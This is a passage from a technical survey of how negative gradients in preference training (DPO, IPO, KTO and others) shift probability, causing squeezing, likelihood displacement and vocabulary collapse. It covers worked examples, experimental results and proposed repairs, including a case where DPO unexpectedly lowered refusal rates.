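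Tajwar and colleagues list several methods that learn from rewards without pushing responses down, such as reward-weighted regression and training on the best of $N$ samples. These methods give each response either a positive weight or none. DPO, by contrast, is closely related to REINFORCE. Guo and colleagues proved that, averaged over all pairs, the DPO loss has the same gradient as the sum of a penalty for leaving the reference model and $-\beta\, \mathbb{E}[s(y) \log \pi(y)]$, where $s(y)$ is a response's average chance of beating another response, minus one half. A response that loses more often than it wins has a negative score, like a below-average sample in reinforcement learning.

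### The methods compared

The table gives the weight on $\nabla \log \pi$ for an unwanted response, or for an unwanted token in unlikelihood training. Comparing raw sizes across rows can mislead, and how the weight changes during training matters more, because common optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel out the overall scale of a loss.

| Method | Data needed | Size of the push | What stops it |
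|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood training | unwanted tokens | $p/(1-p)$ | the token becomes rare |
| DPO | pairs | $\beta/2$ at the start | fades as the pair separates, never reaches zero |
| IPO | pairs | $1/\beta$ at the start | the gap reaches $1/(2\beta)$, then the push reverses |
| SLiC-HF | pairs and target responses | 1 | the preferred response leads by $\delta$ |
| KTO | single responses labelled good or bad | $\lambda_U \beta/4$ at the start | fades as the response moves away from the reference point in either direction |
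| Gradient ascent | bad responses | 1 | nothing in the loss |
| NPO | bad responses | 1 at the start | fades as the response falls below its reference probability |
| D2O | bad responses and $K$ self-generated ones | $\alpha/2$ at the start | fades as the bad response separates from the self-generated average |
| REINFORCE | sampled responses with rewards | shortfall from the average reward | the policy stops generating the response |
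| GRPO | groups of sampled responses with rewards | shortfall in standard deviations | clipping, then the policy stops generating the response |

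## Where the removed probability goes

The loss function determines how strongly training lowers a response's probability. The softmax function mostly determines which other responses become more likely as a result. The same kind of reduction can make a model's output either less varied or more varied.

### One update to four outputs

Consider a model that chooses one output from a short list and has a separate logit for each. The derivative of $\log p_y$ is $1 - p_y$ with respect to the output's own logit and $-p_v$ with respect to any other logit $z_v$. A negative update moves the logits in the opposite direction. With step size $\eta$, the changes are

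$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\, p_v \quad \text{for } v \neq y$$

*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the same rule for a single token in reinforcement learning. The step size can include the weight a loss gives the response, so the rule describes both gradient ascent and DPO's update on the dispreferred response.

The update lowers one token's logit and raises all the others, raising those of the most likely tokens the most. These unequal increases concentrate probability on the most likely token. *SPS* (2026) attributes this concentration to the drop in a single logit, but that drop alone would multiply every other probability by the same factor and leave their proportions unchanged.

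Suppose four outputs, A to D, have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and $\eta = 1$. Pushing down D changes the logits by +0.50, +0.30, +0.15 and −0.95. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit change gives 0.824, 0.405, 0.174 and 0.019. Dividing these by their sum, 1.423, gives the new probabilities. The table shows the result of pushing down each output in turn, with entropy in nats (natural-log units).

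| Output pushed down | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 1.14 |
| D | 0.579 | 0.285 | 0.122 | 0.014 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.612 | 0.301 | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.687 | 0.124 | 0.145 | 0.044 | 0.93 |
| A | 0.324 | 0.433 | 0.186 | 0.056 | 1.20 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by 0.036, but A's probability rises by 0.079. The other 0.043 comes from B and C, which were not penalised. They lose probability even though their logits rise, because A's logit rises more. Pushing down A has the opposite effect, with B, C and D all gaining probability and the entropy rising.

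For small steps, an output that nobody penalised gains probability only if

$$p_v > \sum_u p_u^2 - p_y$$

The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is, and here it is 0.365. When training pushes down D, only outputs with a probability above 0.315 gain, so A is the only one that does. Every alternative gains when training pushes down A, because the right-hand side is then negative. With a step as large as 1, the cut-off is somewhat higher. Language models often give one token most of the probability. If that token has a probability of 0.9, the sum of squares is at least 0.81, so pushing down a very rare token lowers every token except the most likely one.

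A similar condition applies to entropy. Give each output a score $s_v = p_v(\log p_v + H)$, where $H$ is the current entropy. A small negative update then changes the entropy by about

$$\Delta H \approx \eta \left( s_y - \sum_v p_v s_v \right)$$

Entropy therefore rises only if the penalised output scores above the probability-weighted average. In the example, A scores 0.22, B −0.02, C −0.11 and D −0.09, and the average is 0.09, so only penalising A raises the entropy. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) uses a first-order estimate of this kind to predict the direction and relative size of entropy changes in RLVR.

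The table suggests that penalising an output widens the distribution only if that output is the most probable one. B has almost a third of the probability, but penalising it narrows the distribution more than penalising D does. This is an inference from the arithmetic of one idealised update, and it doesn't show how often real training penalises a model's most probable output.

### The squeezing effect

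In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) used the term "squeezing effect" for the movement of probability into the output that was already most likely. They proved that, in a classifier that computes its logits from fixed features, a negative update always lowers the probability of the penalised output and raises that of the most likely alternative, whatever the starting distribution.

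When training penalises an output, the likely outputs among the rest tend to gain probability and the unlikely ones tend to lose it. Fewer outputs tend to gain as the distribution gets sharper, until only the most likely one does. The outputs that lose probability also tend to lose more when the penalised output was already improbable.

Ren and Sutherland add that the most likely output gains more when the penalised output is improbable, but the four-output example is an exception. A gains 0.187 when training pushes down B and only 0.079 when it pushes down D. About 54% of A's gain from pushing down D comes from outputs that training did not penalise, compared with 6% for B, because an improbable output has little probability to lose.

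Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives an intuition for where the removed probability goes. An output's probability can fall because its own logit falls or because the sum in the softmax denominator grows, and that sum is most sensitive to the largest logit. The gradient follows the steepest direction, so it raises the largest logit most.

Ren and Sutherland illustrated the effect with a 50-class classifier, using random features and a learning rate of 0.5. When every class had a probability of about 2%, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the others. In a second, sharper distribution, only classes 5 to 11 were likely. Pushing down class 11, the most likely class, moved its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged.

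Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of about 1 in 100,000, instead raised class 11 sharply and lowered all the other classes, including the fairly likely 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 classes, although a larger effective step may explain part of that. Language models usually choose among more than 50,000 tokens. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in a similar classifier and proposes shrinking the gradient when the penalised output is extremely unlikely.

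Off-policy negatives are riskier because they may contain many tokens that the policy would rarely choose, whereas on-policy negatives consist mostly of likely tokens. The relevant probability is each token's probability given the text before it, since any long response is very unlikely as a whole. Off-policy responses also contain many predictable tokens, so the risk probably comes mainly from the more surprising ones.

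On-policy sampling reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the example, penalising B still moves most of its probability to A, even though the policy would produce B in 30% of samples.

### Tracking probabilities during DPO

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in six language models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they repeatedly measured the log-probability of different responses, including the preferred and dispreferred ones, ChatGPT's paraphrases of both, answers to other questions, unrelated English sentences and random strings of words.

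During off-policy DPO, the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses widened as intended, but almost every tracked response eventually became less likely, including the preferred ones. Paraphrases of dispreferred responses lost probability faster than paraphrases of preferred ones, although neither kind appeared in the training data, so the effects of training spread to similar text. Random word strings, which resemble neither response, also lost probability much faster than during SFT at the same learning rate, which suggests a more general downward pressure.

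To find where the missing probability went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in each preferred response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, or passes through the data. For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred responses from −130 to −90.

This is good evidence that the next-token distributions became sharper, but weaker evidence about what the model would write, because the most likely tokens at successive positions may not form a coherent sentence. The measurement also uses whichever token is most likely each time, so it doesn't show that the tokens that were most likely at the start gained probability.

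Ren later repeated the measurement with random words in place of the preferred response as the preceding text. The most likely tokens gained probability there too, so the sharpening extended to contexts unrelated to the training pairs.

Responses also lost probability faster during DPO after ten epochs of SFT than after one. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to the sharper distribution that long SFT produces, in which dispreferred responses are already improbable. If they are right, some of the narrowing during preference training depends on the SFT stage before it.

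Sharper distributions could also explain the repeated phrases that some models produce after long DPO training. Once a common phrase has most of the probability, sampling rarely produces anything else. Ren's thesis includes examples of a model thanking the user repeatedly or asking a long series of nearly identical questions.

### Supervised training on both responses first

If the harm comes from lowering the probability of responses that are already improbable, making them more probable beforehand should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by running SFT on both the preferred and the dispreferred response to each prompt, then running DPO as usual.

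The experiment compared SFT on both responses with the standard procedure, SFT on preferred responses only, using Qwen1.5-1.8B and 5,000 pairs from the Anthropic data. Both models received two epochs of SFT and then identical DPO training. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku judged their answers to 1,000 test questions. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model trained on both responses.

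| DPO epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo, % | Claude 3 Haiku, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

The model given extra training on worse responses performed slightly worse than the standard model before DPO, but better at every checkpoint afterward. As the theory predicts, the log-probabilities of other responses declined more slowly, and the most likely tokens lost probability at the start of DPO and ended lower than under the standard procedure.

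The size of the benefit is uncertain. With about 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is roughly 1.6 percentage points, so the 51.5% win rate after two epochs, with Claude as the judge, is indistinguishable from a tie. The new procedure also used twice as many examples in the supervised stage, which may have helped in other ways. Ren and Sutherland left degenerate responses out of the comparison, although they report that these were less common with the new procedure. The win rates therefore exclude what may be the clearest symptom of squeezing, and they measure preference rather than variety.

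Even with the remedy, DPO training could run too long. Both judges preferred the model after four epochs to the same model after six, in 63.2% and 53.2% of comparisons.

Training on dispreferred responses is also unattractive when they are dangerous and not just mediocre. Ren acknowledges that DPO might not fully undo the damage and suggests alternatives, such as removing the sensitive parts or using SFT on varied acceptable answers. Varied answers would flatten the distribution around the dispreferred response without teaching the model to produce it.

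### Why the preferred response doesn't cancel the effect

DPO pairs every push down on one output with an equal push up on another, so the squeezing cancels within a single context. For each output $v$ other than the two targets, the negative update raises the logit by $\eta p_v$ and the positive update lowers it by the same amount, so only the targets' logits change. If training pushes B up and D down in the four-output example, the probabilities of A, B, C and D become 0.337, 0.550, 0.101 and 0.012. A and C both lose probability but keep their ratio of ten to three.

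Ren argues that squeezing still appears in DPO because the two responses soon put the model in different contexts. In his example, the preferred response begins "I think" and the dispreferred one "I don't believe". The updates for "I" cancel completely. The context is still the same at the next word, so "think" gains probability and "don't" loses it without any squeezing. After that, the model predicts what follows "I think" in one response and "I don't" in the other, so each negative update acts in a context where no positive update directly offsets it.

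The two kinds of update also accumulate differently over a dataset, which Ren summarizes as "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite." Many words can reasonably complete "My favorite video game is", and different preferred responses will raise the probability of different words, which spreads the probability out. Negative updates also lower different words, but each one moves probability towards whichever word is already most likely.

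He tested the idea with a small model that predicts each token from the one before it, using a vocabulary of 16. He drew the tokens in both the preferred and dispreferred sequences uniformly at random, so there was no real preference to learn. Training on the preferred sequences alone flattened the model's distributions. Training on both kinds, with equal weight, made them noticeably sharper, although the most likely token sometimes changed during training.

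Because its data is random, Ren's experiment shows clearly that paired updates can sharpen a distribution by themselves, but it is also an extreme case. Real preference pairs often share phrases and structure, and a large model responds similarly to similar contexts, so more of the squeezing should cancel than in Ren's experiment, though how much more would have to be measured.

### Two forms of the negative update

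Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, take a more favourable view of negative updates, having trained models on wrong answers alone without the usual loss of variety. Their analysis uses a loss on the probability $p_y$ of each token in a wrong answer, where gradient ascent uses $\log p_y$. The derivative of $p_y$ is $p_y$ times the derivative of its logarithm, so every change in the logits gains an extra factor:

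$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\, p_y (1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\, p_y\, p_v \quad \text{for } v \neq y$$

The direction is the same as before, but the size depends very differently on how likely the penalised output is. The table shows how much the output's own logit falls when $\eta = 1$.

| Probability of the penalised output | Loss on $\log p_y$ | Loss on $p_y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
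| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

With the extra factor, pushing down D in the four-output example lowers the entropy only slightly, from 1.14 to 1.13. Pushing down A still raises it to 1.19. The factor removes most of the harm from penalising rare outputs and keeps most of the benefit from penalising the most likely one.

Zhu and colleagues see several advantages in this form. It makes only very small updates to the many correct and nearly certain tokens in a wrong answer, such as ordinary grammar. It also spreads the freed probability over other tokens in proportion to the probabilities the model already gives them. An entropy bonus, a common term that rewards spread-out distributions, instead lowers the probability of likely tokens even when they are right and raises that of unlikely ones even when they make no sense.

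On-policy sampling produces much the same weighting without changing the loss. REINFORCE draws an output with probability $p_y$ and applies the update for $\log p_y$, so averaged over many samples, each output's update carries a factor of $p_y$, as in the formula above. The loss Zhu and colleagues trained with divides the token's current probability by its probability when the policy generated the sample. At the first update after sampling, these probabilities are equal and the gradient is that of $\log p_y$. The algebra implies that rare outputs escaped heavy penalties in these experiments because the policy seldom sampled them. Whenever the policy did sample a rare token in a wrong answer, that token received a full-sized update.

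Off-policy training lacks this protection because developers choose how often a dispreferred response from a fixed dataset is used in training, however unlikely the policy is to generate it.

Other researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same product of probabilities. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that negative feedback shifts probability to the dominant token at the expense of valid but less likely alternatives, which speeds up a collapse to low entropy. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the narrower claim that whenever the penalised token is not the most likely one, the most likely token's logit rises the most.

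Which view applies seems to depend on whether the model's most likely output is wrong. In the four-output example, on-policy penalties raise the entropy if A is the only wrong answer. If A is the only right answer, penalties on B, C and D lower the entropy by the same amount, to a first approximation, because penalising every sample equally would have no effect on average. By this reasoning, on-policy negatives should make a model's outputs more diverse on problems it usually gets wrong and less diverse on problems it usually gets right. That would often be desirable where one answer is correct, but less so where the penalised responses are merely second best. This prediction is an inference from the formula, and real training could depart from it.

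The effect of a negative update also depends on the number of plausible alternatives. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) show in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* that when several tokens share most of the probability, a negative update on one moves its probability mainly to the others. With four equally likely tokens and $\eta = 1$, their first-order formula gives a fall of about 0.19 for the penalised token. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the fall is only about 0.0001. A negative update can therefore shift probability between tokens that are already plausible, but it has little effect when nearly all the probability is on a mistaken token.

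### Shared parameters

These calculations all treat each context as if it had its own logits. In a real network, contexts share parameters, so each update also affects other tokens and prompts. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* lists this interaction as a limitation of its estimate, along with the effects of the optimiser's momentum, adaptive step sizes and weight decay.

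Shared parameters can spread squeezing or counteract it. Ren finds that the effect on another context depends on how strong the squeezing was in the original context, how similar the network's internal representations of the two contexts are, and how confident the model already is in the second context. His analysis mostly considers the strength of that similarity, but the network can also change the direction of an update between contexts, so an update that favours one token after one prompt may favour a different token after another.

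The theory is less reliable when training substantially changes the network's internal features, though Ren expects only slight changes in much fine-tuning. It also leaves out the attention mechanism, through which a language model relates words to each other. Ren cautions that higher confidence in a correct response doesn't necessarily mean better alignment or reasoning.

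## When preferred responses lose probability too

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' changes in log-probability relative to the reference model, so it can improve while both responses become less likely. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and that of the dispreferred response by 25. The gap is 20, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127, yet the preferred response is about 148 times less likely than before. Raising the preferred response's log-probability by 5 and lowering the dispreferred one's by 15 would give the same loss.

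Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. It happens when training lowers the loss on a dataset but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Other responses must then have gained probability. Displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as a response that means the opposite.

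### One prompt and one word

Researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interactions between many examples or tokens, or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested a case simple enough to rule out these explanations. They trained three models for one epoch of SFT on one-token answers to prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement. They then ran DPO on a single prompt, with one token as the preferred response and another as the dispreferred. The table shows the preferred token's largest drop in probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

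| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Notable gains for answers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

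When the preferred and dispreferred tokens had opposite meanings, the notable gains in probability went to harmless variants of the preferred word, such as "yes" without a capital. When the tokens had similar meanings, some of the probability went to the opposite answer, so training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". Razin and colleagues found similar results without the SFT stage and with IPO in place of DPO. The figures are for the largest fall during training, so the preferred token's final probability may have been somewhat higher.

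### Why similar responses fall together

If every output had its own independent logit, a paired update in one context would always raise the preferred output's probability. When outputs are single tokens, displacement must therefore come from shared parameters. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token also has a list, the unembedding $W_v$, and its logit is the inner product of the two. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which raises the logit of any token whose unembedding has a positive inner product with that direction.

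A made-up example shows how "Yes" can gain probability. Suppose the unembeddings are $(-1, 1)$ for "No", $(-2, 1)$ for "Never" and $(1, 0)$ for "Yes", so that the first number measures agreement. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction $(1, 0)$, which is the unembedding of "Yes".

| Hidden embedding | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 3) | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
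| (1.5, 3) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| (2.5, 3) | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

The ratio of the probability of "No" to that of "Never" rises at each step, as DPO requires. But "Never" is a stronger form of "No", so moving away from it also means moving towards "Yes". The example keeps the unembeddings fixed, whereas in real training they change too, which directly helps raise the preferred token's probability.

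Longer responses follow a similar rule. Let $a$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and $b$ that of the dispreferred response. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* derives, a small DPO step changes the preferred log-probability in proportion to

$$\|a\|^2 - a \cdot b$$

The preferred response loses probability when $a \cdot b$ is larger than $\|a\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the dispreferred response's gradient to be larger. The first condition is common. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a positive $a \cdot b$ for 71.4% of test pairs from UltraFeedback, using Llama-3-8B after SFT.

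Razin and colleagues turned their own analysis into a measure of similarity that is cheap to compute, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $E_w$ and $E_l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings across all positions in the preferred and dispreferred responses. Then

$$\text{CHES} = E_w \cdot E_l - \|E_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the gradient condition but the opposite sign, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely. It also sets a group of coefficients to one, when in reality they vary, though most are positive.

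To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained models on each subset. The higher a subset's scores, the more probability its preferred responses lost, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring subset they gained probability. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the responses and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

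Response length may explain part of this result. Nearly all the hidden embeddings in a model such as Llama-3-8B have positive inner products with each other, so pairs with a long dispreferred response tend to score high. Razin and colleagues later used a length-normalised version of the score to filter data.

### Training a model to refuse

The most worrying case involves safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They sampled two responses from each model for every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. When both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred response.

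DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The only aim of the training was to make the models refuse, so the common tradeoff between helpfulness and caution in safety training can't explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on these pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and moved probability from refusals to harmful answers. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of harmful answers.

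The pairs were on-policy at the start of training, which should reduce the squeezing effect. But on-policy sampling contributed to the problem here, because a model that refuses most of the time will usually produce two refusals. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well. It is more dangerous when the two responses in a pair are similar and the alternatives to both are bad.

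### Small falls and more varied output

Output can even improve while the probability of preferred responses falls modestly. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each at six settings, and tracked the models throughout training. They then used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other competitors.

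The best answers often came from models that gave the preferred responses a moderate probability. Within each method, runs that gave these responses lower probability tended to produce more varied wording across prompts, measured by distinct n-grams with a correction for length. Early in training, this variety and the win rate rose together. Models that gave the preferred responses higher probability recalled facts better on two sets of trivia questions.

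The improvement did not last. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy over the ten most likely next tokens rose at first, then began to fall, often around when the win rate peaked. Shi and colleagues interpret the rise as probability moving from the preferred response's tokens to plausible alternatives, and the fall as a sign that the preferred response's tokens have become too unlikely and others are taking over. Variety across prompts kept rising after entropy began to fall, but they argue that it now came from irrelevant or nonsensical tokens.

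With the hinge loss, entropy among the top ten tokens instead kept rising while their combined probability shrank, so sampling picked unlikely tokens more often. A model that fails this way may switch languages in the middle of an answer. Shi and colleagues suggest tracking both quantities during training and, for example, stopping early once the entropy drops below a set threshold.

These results show that diversity can rise or fall when displacement occurs, but neither measure captures how much full answers differ in meaning. The experiments also varied the strength of training, which affects both likelihood and diversity, so they don't show that the fall in likelihood caused the increase in diversity.

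### Vocabulary collapse with accurate rankings

In extreme cases, the removed probability goes to a token that was almost impossible before training. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank four responses to driving situations by how serious their consequences would be. Their loss compares the average log-probability per token and has no reference model. The trained model ranked the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. However, 89% of the probability lost by other tokens went to a single fragment, "textt", and 96% of the sampled outputs were degenerate. Fourteen of the 17 base models they tested collapsed similarly, some only after longer training.

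This differs from squeezing, which favours outputs that are already likely. In the base models, the winning tokens are typically 17 to 39 nats below the most likely token, or at least 24 million times less likely.

Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the hidden embeddings that is nearly the same at every position and in both preferred and dispreferred responses. In four collapsing runs, the shift lowered the log-probability of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the margin between them by no more than 2.7 on average. A loss based on the margin barely penalises such a shift. As the shift grows, it also raises the logits of tokens whose unembeddings point the same way.

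Their interventions are strong evidence that the shift causes the collapse. Adding the shift to an untrained base model reproduced the failure, while adding random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from a collapsed model's logits cut degenerate outputs from 100% to zero on 60 prompts.

Standard DPO did not collapse. The table compares losses on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The stopping margin is the per-token gap between preferred and dispreferred responses at which a loss almost stops widening that gap. The win rate comes from a reward model that compared each trained model with the model it started from. The SimPO runs in the table updated all the model's parameters.

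| Loss and starting model | Training length | Stopping margin (nats per token) | Degenerate outputs, % | Wins over starting model, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2-7B base | 1× | 42 | 99 | 25 |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model, Llama-2-7B base | 3× | 42 | 99 | 17 |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B base | 1× | 2.4 | 0.7 | 10 |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B base | 3× | 2.4 | 80 | 7 |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 1× | 3.0 | 1.3 | 63 |
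| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3× | 3.0 | 0 | 34 |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B base | 1× | 0.3 | 3 | 68 |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B base | 3× | 0.3 | 1 | 66 |

Li and colleagues attribute DPO's protection from the collapse to its low stopping margin. The reference model does not explain it, because adding one to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse. The gradient of a logistic loss is close to zero once the scaled margin reaches 5. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and an average length of 182 tokens, it reaches that point at $5/(0.1 \times 182) \approx 0.3$ nats per token. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same formula gives 2.7, close to SimPO's margin, so DPO may be less protected at very low values of $\beta$.

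When SimPO training started from an SFT model, the model did not collapse onto one token, but its answers still got worse with longer training. Across 17 runs on Llama-2, the models that ranked unseen responses most accurately tended to produce the worst answers, with a correlation of −0.78 between ranking accuracy and win rate. Those runs differed in several ways, so accurate ranking isn't necessarily harmful, but it is a poor check on whether a model still writes good answers.

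### Repair by adding supervised training

Researchers have proposed many fixes for displacement and squeezing. Shi and colleagues measured how adding SFT affects diversity, while the main tests of the other fixes measured probabilities and answer quality.

Adding SFT on the preferred response, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, means adding $-\alpha \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$ to the DPO loss. The total upward push on the preferred response is then

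$$\beta\, \sigma(-\beta h) + \alpha$$

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) use this expression to show why $\alpha$ is hard to choose. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, DPO contributes 0.05 at the start and SFT contributes 1. DPO's contribution shrinks as the gap widens, while SFT's stays constant. In Cho and colleagues' plot of the loss for a single pair, $\alpha = 0.1$ did not fix DPO's problem, and $\alpha = 10$ moved the policy far from the reference model.

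A related method, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty only when the preferred response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. Cho and colleagues point out that training can still minimise this loss by driving the dispreferred response's probability to zero without raising the preferred one's.

In the refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Shi and colleagues found that the term affected performance mainly by changing the probability of the preferred responses, which it could also push too high. Diversity across prompts was again lower where the preferred responses stayed more likely. Adding the SFT term may therefore undo some of the variety gained when preferred responses become slightly less likely.

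It also did little to prevent vocabulary collapse. After three times the usual training on the driving data, one rare token still received 71% of the removed probability with the SFT term and 81% with DPO-Positive. However, only 2% of sampled outputs were degenerate with the SFT term, compared with 24% with DPO-Positive.

### Repair by removing similar pairs

Near-duplicate pairs are easy to find in preference datasets. Yang and colleagues show an UltraFeedback pair in which both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the preferred one adds that Dan is the protagonist. In mathematics, two solutions may differ by a single digit. *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model assigns 0.8 to the right digit and 0.05 to the wrong one, with every other token identical. The two solutions then differ in log-probability by only 2.8. If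 the reference model gave them equal probability, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would still weight the pair's gradient at 86% of its initial value, although the model already assigns much more probability to the right answer.

Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs in their refusal data with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. DPO also avoided displacement when they used responses that came from many different models and were labelled by people, which suggests that collecting more distinct pairs can work as well as discarding similar ones.

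Filtering is the best-supported fix for this failure, but it discards at least 85% of the data. Some similar pairs also teach important distinctions, as in the mathematics example.

### Repair by weakening the negative push

*Gradient-Gated DPO* reduces the push on a dispreferred response once that response is already improbable. It computes $s$, the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and from it a weight called a gate:

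$$g = \sigma(\alpha(s - \tau)), \qquad \alpha = 50,\ \tau = 0.10$$

The gate is 0.99 when $s = 0.20$, 0.5 when $s = 0.10$ and 0.08 when $s = 0.05$. It never drops below about 0.007. Training treats $g$ as a constant and multiplies the dispreferred response's log-ratio by it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - g \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

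In the earlier example, with log-ratios of −5 and −25, setting $s = 0.05$ makes the gate shrink −25 to −1.9. The gap is then −3.1 and the loss is 0.86, above its starting value of 0.693, so the fall in the preferred response's probability now counts as a failure. The upward push on the preferred response is 4.8 times as strong as in DPO at the same point, and the downward push on the dispreferred one is 37% as strong. Besides protecting the dispreferred response, the gate therefore keeps the upward push on the preferred one active for longer.

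A second version bases the gate on the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, with $\tau = 0.005$. This version detects a few very unlikely tokens that an average would hide, but its gate can't fall below 0.44.

The table shows changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M, a small model, after training on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The preferred column averages over the original responses and their variants.

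| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO, average probability | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, tenth percentile | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Gating reversed the fall, and preferred responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Results with standard DPO varied widely. With LLaMA-7B, preferred responses lost almost no probability on one dataset and gained some on the other, so the problem is not universal. Running SFT on both the preferred and dispreferred responses first, which had improved Ren and Sutherland's win rates, did not help preferred responses here.

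The evidence that gating improves output is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged answers to 30 prompts and favoured the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons. With so few prompts, a win rate near 60% could easily be due to chance, and both the gated and the standard models often produced looping text. The unrelated text in the table includes shuffled words and answers to other questions, so a model can preserve its probability without preserving a variety of good answers.

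Several other methods weaken the same push:

- DPO-Shift multiplies the dispreferred log-ratio by a factor below one. Yang and colleagues found that this raises preferred probabilities at the cost of a smaller margin, and report better chat quality than DPO on two larger models.
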